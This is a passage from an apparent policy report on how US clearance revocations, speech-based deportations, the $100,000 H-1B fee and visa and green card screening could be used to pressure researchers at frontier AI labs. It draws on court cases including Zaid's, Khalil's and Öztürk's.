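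The direct damage to SentinelOne was slight. Fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, and the company had more than two thousand staff. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Trump orders revocation of security clearances for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne*, the company said these employees had clearances only where government procedures required them for securing government systems. It promised to cooperate with any review and called the White House a crucial partner, but did not defend Krebs.

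Krebs resigned a week later to fight the administration full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Cyber Chief Targeted by Trump Vows to Fight Administration* (2025). His departure also ended the association that had made SentinelOne a target of the order, whether or not anyone there had asked him to leave.

Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that the industry had gone mostly quiet, although Krebs was well regarded in it. Many security firms sell to the government and employ far more cleared people than SentinelOne does. By suspending a few clearances, the president had shown every such firm that hiring one of his critics could put its government work at risk.

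### How one manager can cost a company its classified work

SentinelOne's loss was small partly because so little of its business was classified. A company that wants classified contracts also needs a facility clearance, and to keep it, certain managers must have clearances of their own. For defense work the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the process:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, sponsors the company because it needs the company for classified work. The company cannot sponsor itself.
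2. The company signs a security agreement with the government and discloses its foreign owners, lenders and income. If foreigners could influence its decisions, it must first agree to measures that keep them away from classified work.
3. It names its key managers. The most senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all get clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors and senior officers must get them too, unless the board formally excludes them from classified information and from decisions about it.
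4. The agency grants the facility clearance, inspects the company from time to time, and requires it to report changes in ownership or management.

Suppose an AI lab has a facility clearance and its chief executive is the senior manager under these rules. She criticizes the administration's military use of AI, and the president orders agencies to revoke her clearance. The lab's board cannot exclude her as it could an ordinary director, because the rules require the person in her position to be cleared. Until the lab resolves this, the security agency can invalidate the facility clearance. The lab could not then win new classified contracts or receive new classified material, though its existing projects might continue if the customer agreed. If the problem lasted, the agency could revoke the facility clearance, and every engineer on classified projects would have to stop that work, even if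 their own clearances were still valid.

The board could replace the chief executive. It could also move the classified work into a subsidiary with its own cleared managers and formally exclude the parent company from that work, as firms with foreign owners sometimes do. This restructuring would take months and would separate the lab's leaders from the government's most sensitive uses of their technology. A lab whose chief executive is not a citizen would need a similar structure from the start.

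Krebs was in charge of intelligence and policy at SentinelOne. The holder of that post does not always need a clearance, so the company could probably have replaced or excluded him without much trouble. But the memorandum also covered his colleagues, and an order that suspends every clearance in a company includes those of the managers on whom its facility clearance depends.

### The law firms and Mark Zaid

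In March and April 2025, Trump also issued orders against several large law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders suspended the clearances of everyone at each firm, restricted the lawyers' access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose any dealings with the firm. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued.

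All four firms won. Judge Richard Leon struck down the entire order against WilmerHale on May 27, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Judge Loren AliKhan permanently blocked the whole order and noted that every court to rule on these orders so far had found grave constitutional violations. But the clearances were one part of a wider campaign against the firms' clients and contracts, and the judges could see retaliation in the orders as a whole.

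Mark Zaid's case is more directly about clearances. Zaid, a Washington lawyer, has spent more than thirty years representing whistleblowers, intelligence officers and other government employees, often in cases involving secrets. One of his clients was the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke access to classified information for a list of people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Zaid. Zaid sued in May.

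Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid on December 23. He accepted that courts may not second-guess a prediction about whether someone can be trusted with secrets, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. But he held that they may review how the government made its decision, and the government had given Zaid no individual process. Ali found that the revocation was likely unlawful retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients. He also thought it had probably denied Zaid due process, by shutting him out of his profession and branding him disloyal without a hearing, and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

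In support, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted an argument appeals judge Raymond Randolph made more than thirty years earlier. Randolph wrote that even if the president alone decides who sees secrets, nobody would suggest that officials could search homes at random, without warrants, to help him decide.

Ali's ruling gives Zaid less than the law firms won. It is a preliminary injunction that protects only him while the case continues, and agencies can still revoke his clearance through the normal process for their own reasons. In January 2026 the administration agreed to restore his clearance during its appeal, but according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, the administration left open the possibility of intelligence agencies trying to revoke it again.

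The government also appealed the law firms' victories. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop those cases and then changed its mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The Department of Justice (2026) filed its opening brief on March 6. Three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on May 14. After the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks. The judges do not appear to have issued one by early December 2026. If they have not, all five injunctions still stand, and no appeals court has decided whether a president may use clearances in this way.

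### Discretion and retaliation

The government relies on the constitutional reasoning in *Egan*. It argues that the president is responsible for the nation's secrets, so he must be able to cut off access immediately for anyone he distrusts, without explaining himself to a judge who knows less about the danger. If courts made an exception for bad motives, almost anyone who lost a clearance could allege one, and judges would have to examine the reasons for thousands of decisions, some of them classified. The government also cites *Lee v. Garland* (2024), in which the same appeals court rejected an FBI agent's challenge to the loss of his clearance.

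*DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, told the judges at the hearing that courts could not review the revocation of a security clearance, even if the reason was the person's race or religion, or a refusal to pay a million-dollar bribe. On this view, a president could lawfully revoke the clearance of every engineer who had signed an open letter against him, and the engineers could seek help only from Congress or the voters.

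Paul Clement, a former solicitor general who argued for the firms, replied that no one had made a security judgment for the court to respect. He told the judges that one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review and lost it within weeks, when the government suspended the clearances of everyone at the firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers. According to The Texas Lawbook, he added that the government did not try to defend the suspensions on their merits. The *Amicus brief of Former Senior Government Officials* (2026) makes a similar point, calling the national security reasons a pretext.

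Clement's argument is persuasive about orders like these. *Egan* requires judges to defer to expert predictions about individuals, and nobody made such predictions about the reservists at Perkins Coie or the engineers at SentinelOne. But the government has a better chance of saving the clearance suspensions than any other part of the orders. Judge Neomi Rao, the one Trump appointee on the panel, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the dispute over them. The judges could restore the firms' access to buildings and contracts and let the suspensions stand.

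Even a complete victory for Zaid and the firms would protect people mainly from open retaliation. Trump published his reasons and named whole organizations, which gave the judges evidence of his motive. A more careful administration could have an agency reopen one engineer's file, cite her parents in Shanghai or an unreported trip, and follow every step of Order 12968. She might suspect the real reason was her public criticism, but she would struggle to prove it, and a court would probably defer to the agency.

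A threat can also work before any court rules on it. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* reports that nine other large firms made deals with Trump instead of suing, together offering nearly $1 billion in free legal services. They presumably knew they had a strong case, but a firm can lose clients while it waits for a ruling.

### Who has a clearance to lose

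Losing a clearance matters only to people who need classified information for their work. Zaid could not represent many of his clients without one, and a physicist who designs warheads could not do her job at all. An engineer who trains a commercial language model has no clearance and does not need one. The president's order affected very few of SentinelOne's employees.

Frontier labs decide how far to expose their staff to this pressure. Each classified contract they accept increases the number of employees the government can take off a project and the revenue that depends on their managers' clearances. A cleared researcher who loses access can usually move to the commercial side of the same lab, keeping the same salary and often working on similar technical problems. Oppenheimer's younger colleagues in weapons research could not do this. To put pressure on researchers outside classified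 work, the government would have to extend its vetting to unclassified work or use the visas of those who are not citizens.

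## Deportation and visa refusal over speech: Khalil, Öztürk and Imran Ahmed

In March 2025 US immigration agents began arresting foreign students and scholars, both visa holders and permanent residents, who had protested against Israel's war in Gaza or criticized it in print. That December the State Department applied similar reasoning to people who work on online safety. It told consulates to look for them among H-1B applicants, and it imposed visa bans on four Europeans and on Imran Ahmed, a British campaigner who already lived in Washington with a green card. The powers used in these cases also cover foreign AI researchers.

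### Visa revocation and the foreign-policy ground

The Immigration and Nationality Act lets a consular officer or the secretary of state revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion. The act lists no grounds for revocation, so they do not have to show that the visa holder committed a crime, lied or violated a condition of the visa. Courts can review a revocation only in a removal case where it is the sole ground for removal.

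Courts give consuls similar latitude to refuse visas. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited the Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel to lecture, but the attorney general refused to waive a ban on communists entering the country. The Supreme Court held that if the government gives a legitimate reason in good faith, judges will not question it, even when Americans claim a First Amendment right to hear the speaker.

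Neither power applies to a permanent resident, who needs no visa to live in the country. But another part of the act makes any non-citizen deportable if the secretary of state has reasonable ground to believe that her presence or activities would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences." Congress barred the secretary from relying on statements, beliefs or associations that are lawful in the United States unless he personally determines that her presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. Once he has done so, the case against a permanent resident can rest on lawful speech alone. A matching provision lets officials refuse a foreigner entry on the same grounds.

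US administrations had rarely used the removal ground before 2025. The Clinton administration tried it in 1995 against Mario Ruiz Massieu, a former Mexican deputy attorney general, after judges had repeatedly refused to extradite him. Judge Maryanne Trump Barry declared the provision unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed her without ruling on the constitutional question, because Ruiz Massieu had not first gone through the immigration courts. In 1999 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, held that a reasoned letter from the secretary of state was enough to prove the government's case.

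### Mahmoud Khalil

Khalil, a permanent resident of Palestinian descent, was a spokesman and negotiator for student protesters at Columbia University in 2024. Agents arrested him in the lobby of his university residence in March 2025, according to Arab News' *Pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil to appeal to US Supreme Court to avoid*. They moved him 1,300 miles to Louisiana while his wife was eight months pregnant. He spent 104 days in custody and missed the birth of his first child, according to the ACLU of New Jersey's *Appeals Court in Mahmoud Khalil's Case Decides Federal Court Lacks Jurisdiction Until*.

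Secretary of State Marco Rubio invoked the foreign-policy ground, arguing that Khalil's presence undermined American efforts against antisemitism. Prosecutors did not charge Khalil with a crime. On April 11, 2025, Jamee Comans, an immigration judge in Louisiana, found him removable. She ruled that the law gave Rubio "unilateral judgment" and that she had no authority to override it, according to Townhall's *Immigration Board Denies Mahmoud Khalil's Bid to Dismiss Deportation Case* (2026).

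Khalil had also filed a habeas corpus petition, asking a federal court to decide whether his detention was lawful. Judge Michael Farbiarz in New Jersey found Rubio's use of the foreign-policy ground probably unconstitutional, barred the government from relying on it, and ordered Khalil's release in June 2025. By then the government had added a second charge, that Khalil had left past work and associations off his green card application. An immigration judge later ordered him deported to Algeria or Syria on that charge. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group representing him, cites internal documents as evidence that officials had found no basis for the second charge before they detained him.

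In January 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed Farbiarz by two votes to one. It held that Khalil had sued too early, because the immigration act sends claims like his through the immigration courts first. It did not decide whether the government could deport him for his speech. Click2Houston's *Pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil wants Supreme Court to weigh in on deportation* (2026) explains that the immigration courts belong to the Justice Department. Their judges cannot strike down an act of Congress. On this reading, an independent judge can consider Khalil's First Amendment claim only after he has lost before an immigration judge and again before the board.

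Waiting also weakens the claim. An appeals court normally relies on the immigration judge's record, and in NYCLU's *Opening Brief on Appeal* (2026), Khalil's lawyers complained that the judge had refused requests for evidence they needed to prove retaliation. The government can also influence which appeals court hears the case, because the appeal goes to the circuit where the immigration judge completed the proceedings. Khalil lived in New York, but agents took him to Louisiana, so his appeal goes to the Fifth Circuit, one of the most conservative in the country.

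The board issued a final removal order on April 9, 2026. It upheld both the foreign-policy ground and the charge about his application, according to Konnath's *Immigration Board Won't Undo Removable Finding For Khalil* (2026). His lawyers had told the board a month earlier that the foreign-policy ground was not before it, and they say the decision violated Farbiarz's order. The government could not yet remove Khalil because his habeas case was still pending, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Trump Administration's Board of Immigration Appeals Denies Mahmoud Khalil’s Bid to Throw* (2026).

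On May 22 the full Third Circuit voted six to five not to rehear the case. The six judges in the majority were all Republican appointees, and the five who wanted a rehearing were all Democratic appointees. Judge Cheryl Krause warned in dissent that the courts would "leave the Executive Branch to check itself." According to Deese (2026), in *Mahmoud Khalil asks Supreme Court to hear deportation case*, Khalil asked the Supreme Court on October 19 to decide whether judges can review his detention before the immigration proceedings end. The petition appears to have still been pending in early December.

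The Second Circuit has taken the same view as the Third in the case of Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia activist. He had been a permanent resident for more than a decade when agents arrested him at his citizenship interview in Vermont. A federal judge released him in April 2025. The Board of Immigration Appeals later found him removable solely because of Rubio's determination and declined to consider his constitutional arguments, according to ACLU's *28j Letter re Board of Immigration Appeals Decision* (2026). Sundaram's *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit ordered the lower court to dismiss his suit in July 2026.

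### Rümeysa Öztürk

Öztürk came from Turkey on a student visa and was a doctoral student in child development at Tufts University. In 2024 she and several other students published an opinion piece in the campus newspaper criticizing the university's response to the war. A year later the State Department revoked her visa without telling her, and on March 25, 2025, plainclothes agents arrested her on the street. Her lawyer could not locate her for nearly 24 hours while agents took her through Vermont to Louisiana, according to ACLU of Vermont's *Ozturk v. Hyde*.

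Raymond (2026) reported in *Pro-Palestinian Tufts University graduate targeted by Trump administration returns to Turkey* that the article was the only basis the authorities gave for revoking Öztürk's visa. The revocation did not end her status, but the government used it to open a removal case. The government also terminated her record in the database that tracks foreign students. In December 2025, a judge ordered the record restored, which let her take full part in her studies and training again. If officials terminated the record of a graduate working at an AI company on OPT, the graduate might have to stop work immediately.

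Öztürk won far more than Khalil did. A federal judge in Vermont released her on bail after 45 days. In January 2026 an immigration judge ended the removal case because the government had not proved she was removable. The government appealed, and in April it fired the judge. A week later Öztürk's lawyers announced a settlement that ended all the litigation. In it, the government acknowledged that she had been in the country lawfully throughout. She had completed her doctorate in February and went home, as she said she had always planned.

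A student in Öztürk's position might now spend longer in detention. Her lawyers filed in Massachusetts while agents were holding her in Vermont, so the case moved to a Vermont judge, who was willing to hear it. The Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, had not ruled on her case when she settled, but three months later it ruled that another Vermont judge had no jurisdiction over Mahdawi's. Jessie Rossman, one of Öztürk's lawyers, had warned in a statement from the ACLU of Vermont that if detainees had no access to federal judges, the government could hold any non-citizen for months over speech simply by starting removal proceedings at the same time.

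Neither appeals court's ruling binds judges in California, where most frontier lab staff work. But lawyers generally have to file a habeas petition in the district where the detainee is at the time. If agents flew an engineer from San Francisco to Louisiana before her lawyers filed, she would probably lose the benefit of any more favorable rule in California.

### Imran Ahmed

Ahmed is the chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies hate speech and misinformation on social media and tests AI chatbots for harmful answers. Elon Musk's company X sued the group in 2023 over its research, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2024. Ahmed's wife and child are American citizens.

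In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans on foreign-policy grounds, accusing them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with regulation. A visa ban has little effect on a permanent resident who stays in the country, but Rubio could use the same reasoning to have Ahmed deported. Ahmed sued before anyone arrested him, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

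He kept that protection for more than eight months. On September 8, 2026, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the suit. She wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action," but that a recent appellate ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). That ruling was presumably the Second Circuit's in Mahdawi's case. She kept the restraining order in place for five more business days so that he could appeal. Ahmed had not been detained, but after those five days he needed a higher court's order to be sure he would not be.

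Ahmed's case is the closest of the three to the AI industry because the government objected to his professional research on technology companies, not to a protest or writing about a war. He had a green card, an American family and experienced lawyers, but a trial judge still lacked the power to decide whether deporting him for that research would be constitutional.

### The instruction on online-safety workers

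Early that December, the State Department had also instructed consular officers to check the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants and accompanying relatives for work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety. If an officer found that an applicant had been responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected expression in the United States, the officer was to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible for a visa. The instruction applied to both first-time and repeat applicants.

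Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, objects that only a government can censor protected expression in the legal sense, while a private platform that removes a post is exercising its own rights. He adds that much of the work, such as keeping images of child abuse off a site, has little to do with removing opinions. The department answers that foreigners who help suppress what Americans say online have no claim to come and work in America. Under the instruction, which did not disqualify everyone in these jobs, consular officers had to judge from a résumé whether an applicant's former employer had moderated content or censored it.

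Frontier labs hire people for similar work. These employees write the rules on what a chatbot will refuse to do, look for abuse of the company's products, and test models for dangerous or hateful output. Some of them learned to do this work at social media companies. An engineer already working in the United States would face the question the next time she renewed her visa abroad.

The San Francisco-based Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued over the wider policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and online hate, or denying them visas. On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked the government from enforcing it. He found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it treated research and advocacy in favor of more content moderation as a reason to exclude or remove people. Boasberg thought researchers could reasonably fear for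 their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation" (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*).

Boasberg could rule on the policy although other judges could not rule on Khalil's or Ahmed's detention, probably because the coalition challenged a general rule rather than one person's deportation. Groups can therefore still win early rulings that individuals cannot. But the order is hard to enforce in consulates, where an officer who distrusts an applicant's past can refuse her on other grounds or leave her application in administrative processing for months.

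### More than 300,000 revocations

The State Department announced in August 2026 that it had revoked more than 175,000 visas since President Trump returned to office. On October 20 it put the total at over 300,000, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). Based on the announcement dates, it revoked about 125,000 visas in ten weeks, more than five times the earlier daily rate.

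Most of the revocations had nothing to do with speech. The department attributed the majority of the first 175,000 to criminal activity, and named assault, drunk driving, theft and drug crimes as the leading causes. It used the phrase "law enforcement encounters," which can include arrests that never led to a conviction. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reports that the department gave examples but no names or evidence to verify them.

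The State Department said it had revoked the visas of several foreigners for celebrating the September 2025 assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. One of them had said that Kirk "died too late." Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau had asked the public to send him such comments and said consular officials would monitor the replies to his post.

The total matters to AI researchers mainly because it shows that the department can cancel visas in bulk. Revoking a visa takes an official far less effort than building a deportation case, and an engineer with an old drunk-driving arrest could lose hers even if no one in Washington had heard of her employer. If she had criticized the government, she would find it very hard to prove that this was the cause, as she would if she lost a clearance.

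### Privilege and free speech

The government argues that no foreigner has a right to enter the United States, so it can withdraw its permission from those it admits. A State Department spokesperson told Greene that the secretary has "broad discretionary authority to revoke visas." The Supreme Court called admission a privilege in 1950, when it let the government exclude Ellen Knauff, the German-born wife of an American soldier, without a hearing. Two years later, in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy*, it upheld the deportation of long-settled immigrants who had once belonged to the Communist Party. The government also argues that foreign policy is the president's responsibility and that judges cannot measure the diplomatic harm one person may do.

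Khalil and the others reply that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects everyone living in the country. They can cite *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court overturned the deportation order against Harry Bridges, an Australian who led the dockworkers' union, and wrote that resident foreigners have freedom of speech and of the press. They argue that the government may set conditions on a benefit but may not withdraw it to punish an opinion. *Harisiades* is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Court tested those deportations against the free speech rule it then applied to citizens, and it has since made that rule far more protective.

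District judges who reached the constitutional question have mostly agreed with them. Besides Farbiarz and Boasberg, a judge in Massachusetts ruled that the policy of arresting and detaining scholars such as Öztürk violated the First Amendment. On August 28, 2026, Judge Noel Wise in San Jose held unconstitutional the laws the administration had used to cancel students' visas and start deportations over pro-Palestinian speech. She wrote that the country is weaker when people, citizens or not, must "self-censor and 'behave'" to avoid retaliation (Raymond, 2026, *Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*).

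The free speech argument is strong for people living in the United States and weak for those applying from abroad, whom the Supreme Court has never treated as having the same rights. Even for residents, the district judges' rulings have given limited protection so far. The Second and Third Circuits have ruled on when a person may sue but left open whether the government may deport someone for lawful speech. Three months after Wise's decision, an immigration judge cleared the way for the deportation of Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University scholar who had publicly opposed the war. Deese (2026) reports in *Judge clears way for deportation of Georgetown scholar* that his separate challenge is before the Supreme Court.

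### Detention before judgment

The government can lose such a case and still get much of what it wanted. Öztürk won her release, the restoration of her student record and her immigration case, and the litigation brought out internal documents that embarrassed the government. But she had spent 45 days in a Louisiana facility and more than a year in court over a student newspaper article. Other foreign students could see what might happen to them if they published a similar article, whatever a judge later decided.

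An older case lasted twenty years. In 1987 the government tried to deport eight activists in Los Angeles, seven Palestinians and a Kenyan, over their alleged support for a Palestinian faction. Two were permanent residents. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the eight could not stop the proceedings early by arguing that the government had singled them out for their politics. The government dropped the case in 2007 without having deported any of them.

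Even a wealthy AI company could not shorten an employee's detention, and she would do no research while in custody. Many engineers would presumably keep quiet to avoid the risk, especially those with children or a pending green card application. If the government used this power on AI researchers, it would also risk losing frightened engineers to London, Toronto or Beijing.

As of early December 2026, no researcher at a frontier lab is publicly known to have lost a visa or faced deportation over speech. Anthropic warned of targeted visa actions in its share offering but named no case. An arrest like Khalil's would be much harder to hide than a visa refusal, which could easily go unnoticed because visa records are confidential and the applicant and her employer may not want to anger the officials who will decide her next application.

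## Work visas and green cards of AI staff, 2025 and 2026

Immigration agents arrested Khalil and Öztürk because officials objected to what they had said. Most foreign staff at AI labs will never be arrested for what they say, but they regularly need the government to approve a petition, a visa or a green card. A slow or unexplained decision can keep a researcher from her work even if no official has anything against her.

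### Kai Chen

In April 2025 the US government refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for twelve years. She had to leave the country soon after learning of the decision, according to Aaj News' *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist* (2025). Her colleague Noam Brown announced the refusal on X and called her one of the best AI researchers he had worked with. Another colleague, Dylan Hunn, described her as essential to GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

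"Really sucks to get denied after waiting for so long," Chen wrote. The reason for the refusal is not publicly known. The Chicago radio station WLS-AM reported that she had completed her application before she joined OpenAI, and it expected the matter to end well. There was later talk of a paperwork mistake. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications made inside the country, does not normally discuss individual cases, and nothing public suggests that officials singled Chen out over her employer or her opinions.

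OpenAI could keep paying Chen, hire lawyers and sponsor her again, but it could not make USCIS reverse its decision. She presumably had to leave because her permission to stay depended on the pending application. Many applicants let their temporary status lapse while they wait, since a pending application allows them to stay and get a work permit. If USCIS then refuses the green card, they have no other status that lets them stay. A colleague who had kept her H-1B status could have continued working after the same refusal.

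Chen planned to work from an Airbnb in Vancouver until the problem was solved. There appears to be no public information on whether she later got her green card. OpenAI probably lost little of her work in the meantime, but a Chinese researcher could hardly have done the same job from Beijing.

### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new skilled workers on H-1B visas from entering the United States unless their employers paid $100,000. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Suspends the Entry of Certain Alien Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the aim was to curb abuses that displace American workers and undermine national security. In the proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), Trump accused some employers of using the H-1B program to hold down wages.

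The H-1B fee applied only to petitions that employers filed after September 21, 2025, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), so people who already had H-1B visas could still use them. Employers also did not owe the fee for workers already in the United States who changed to H-1B status or extended it there. A lab would therefore have to pay the fee to recruit a researcher from Zurich, but ordinarily not to hire a new Stanford graduate on a student visa. If the graduate left the country before USCIS approved her change of status, however, the lab could owe the fee.

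Employers and states challenged the fee in several courts. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it in a suit by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, finding that Congress had given the president broad power to restrict entry. Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down on June 8, 2026, in a suit by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He treated the fee as a tax, which only Congress can authorize. Foley & Lardner's *Immigration Now (at Least for a While) Costs Less* (2026) adds that he found the fee "arbitrary and capricious," partly because officials had not explained why they needed to impose it at once.

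Four days later Sorokin paused his own ruling so that the government could ask a higher court for a longer stay, and USCIS could again demand the $100,000 fee, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *Federal judge blocks $100,000 fee* (2026). The appeals court in Boston denied the longer stay on July 24 (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A federal judge in California has also thrown out the agencies' instructions for collecting the fee. The agencies had skipped the public rulemaking the law requires, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

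On September 18, 2026, Trump extended the fee until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The earlier rulings against the fee appear to have still been in force in early December, so the government could not collect it. A lab planning to hire from abroad in 2027 cannot be sure that will last.

### An exemption at the secretary's discretion

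The proclamation also contains an exemption, quoted in WilmerHale's *New Proclamation Restricts Entry of H-1B Visa Holders and Imposes $100,000 Fee* (2025). The secretary of homeland security can lift the restriction for one person, "all aliens working for a company, or all aliens working in an industry." The secretary must find that hiring them is in the national interest and poses no threat to American security or welfare. The proclamation leaves the decision to the secretary's discretion and sets no deadline for it and no standard for judging the national interest.

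USCIS guidance of October 20, reprinted as *Presidential Proclamation on Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), required an employer to file its petition with proof that it had paid the fee or that the secretary had granted an exception. USCIS said exceptions would be extraordinarily rare. To get one, an employer had to show, among other things, that no American was available for the job and that charging the fee would significantly undermine US interests.

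A discretionary exemption from a fee gives a company a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it. A fixed fee gives the government little leverage, because the company either pays it or decides the recruit is not worth the money, and either way owes officials nothing. Suppose two labs each want to bring in fifty researchers from abroad. The secretary exempts one, and the other, which recently criticized the administration's AI policy, must pay $5 million. The secretary need not give reasons, so the second lab's executives will wonder whether the criticism mattered, and they may keep quiet next time even though no official has threatened them.

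Some evidence suggests that companies are right to think this way. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues, 2025) examined several thousand requests for relief from the tariffs Trump put on Chinese goods in his first term. Companies that had given money to Republican politicians were more likely to get an exemption, and companies that had given to Democrats were less likely. The data did not show how officials reached their decisions, and donors may have differed from other applicants in ways it did not capture. But trade officials had published criteria for those requests, and the proclamation contains far less that the secretary can be held to.

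The government has an ordinary reason for such a clause. Under a flat fee, a rural hospital that cannot find an American doctor would pay as much as an outsourcing company, and listing every deserving case in advance would be difficult. Immigration law has long included national interest waivers.

The exemption from the $100,000 fee matters less to a frontier lab than to a small employer. Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, so OpenAI or Google could pay the fee for anyone it wanted. A university group or a young company with ten employees could not, so it would have far more reason to seek the secretary's favor. No employer needs the exemption while the courts block the fee.

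### Screening and the advice not to travel

Spending money does little to shorten the wait for a visa at a consulate. On December 3, 2025, the State Department announced that from December 15 it would review the online presence of all H-1B applicants and the family members applying with them, as it already did for students. It told applicants to set their social media profiles to public. The department described every visa decision as a national security decision and said it used all available information to identify people who might be a threat. Consular officers also received an instruction in December to look for former content moderators.

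Consulates cut the number of interviews they held each day because reading applicants' social media posts takes time. Many consulates in India moved December and January appointments to March or later. Applicants had few ways around the delay, because the State Department had told them in September to apply in the country where they lived or held citizenship. An Indian engineer living in San Francisco, for example, could no longer count on renewing her visa on a weekend trip to Vancouver.

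Through their outside immigration lawyers, Google and Apple told employees on visas not to leave the United States because they might be unable to return, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *80% of companies have an immigrant in a top leadership role*. The warnings mainly concerned staff who would need a new visa to return. Google's lawyers mentioned delays of up to twelve months at some consulates. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the advice almost certainly covered some AI researchers.

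Hiba Mona Anver, an immigration lawyer whom Rogelberg quotes, said in May 2026 that policy changes had stranded employees in India, away from their families, for months, and that many had still not returned. An engineer stranded there keeps her job only as long as her employer is willing and able to let her work remotely, and export rules may bar her from doing the most sensitive parts of that job from abroad.

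Because of the screening policy, staff at two of the world's largest technology companies gave up weddings, funerals and conferences, or took a serious risk by traveling to them. The policy did not forbid travel, and the State Department could reasonably want to know more about the people it admits. The government could reduce workers' dependence on renewing visas abroad. In early 2024 the department renewed some H-1B visas by mail inside the United States, in a pilot open to 20,000 applicants.

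### Green cards from inside the country

Most people who get a green card through work already live in the United States and apply from there, through a process called adjustment of status. In a memorandum dated May 21, 2026, *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace*, USCIS cast doubt on whether they could continue to do so. The agency told its officers to treat approval as an extraordinary favor, on the grounds that the normal route is to apply for an immigrant visa at a consulate abroad.

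The press announcement the next day, USCIS's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’ Only in* (2026), went further. A spokesman said that students, temporary workers and others on short-term visas would have to go home to seek a green card "except in extraordinary circumstances." He argued that the change would restore the original purpose of the law, spare the government from having to find and deport people who stayed after a refusal, and free its officers for other work.

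JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026) points out that the memorandum is narrower than the announcement, since people can still apply from inside the country. The memorandum also treats H-1B workers better than students or tourists. The law lets H-1B holders plan to stay permanently while on a temporary visa, and USCIS reminded officers that applying for a green card is consistent with that status. But USCIS added in a footnote that keeping such a status is not enough on its own to earn approval.

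A USCIS officer must weigh all relevant factors, including family ties, immigration history and moral character, and decide whether approval is in the best interest of the United States. An applicant with nothing against her may still be refused. If the officer refuses her, he must explain in writing why the negative factors outweighed the positive ones. She may have trouble challenging his reasoning in court, because USCIS maintains that courts cannot review its findings. It cites *Patel v. Garland* (2022), in which the Supreme Court barred federal courts from reviewing the facts behind a similar decision. That case concerned a man already facing deportation, and the justices left open whether the same bar covers decisions by USCIS.

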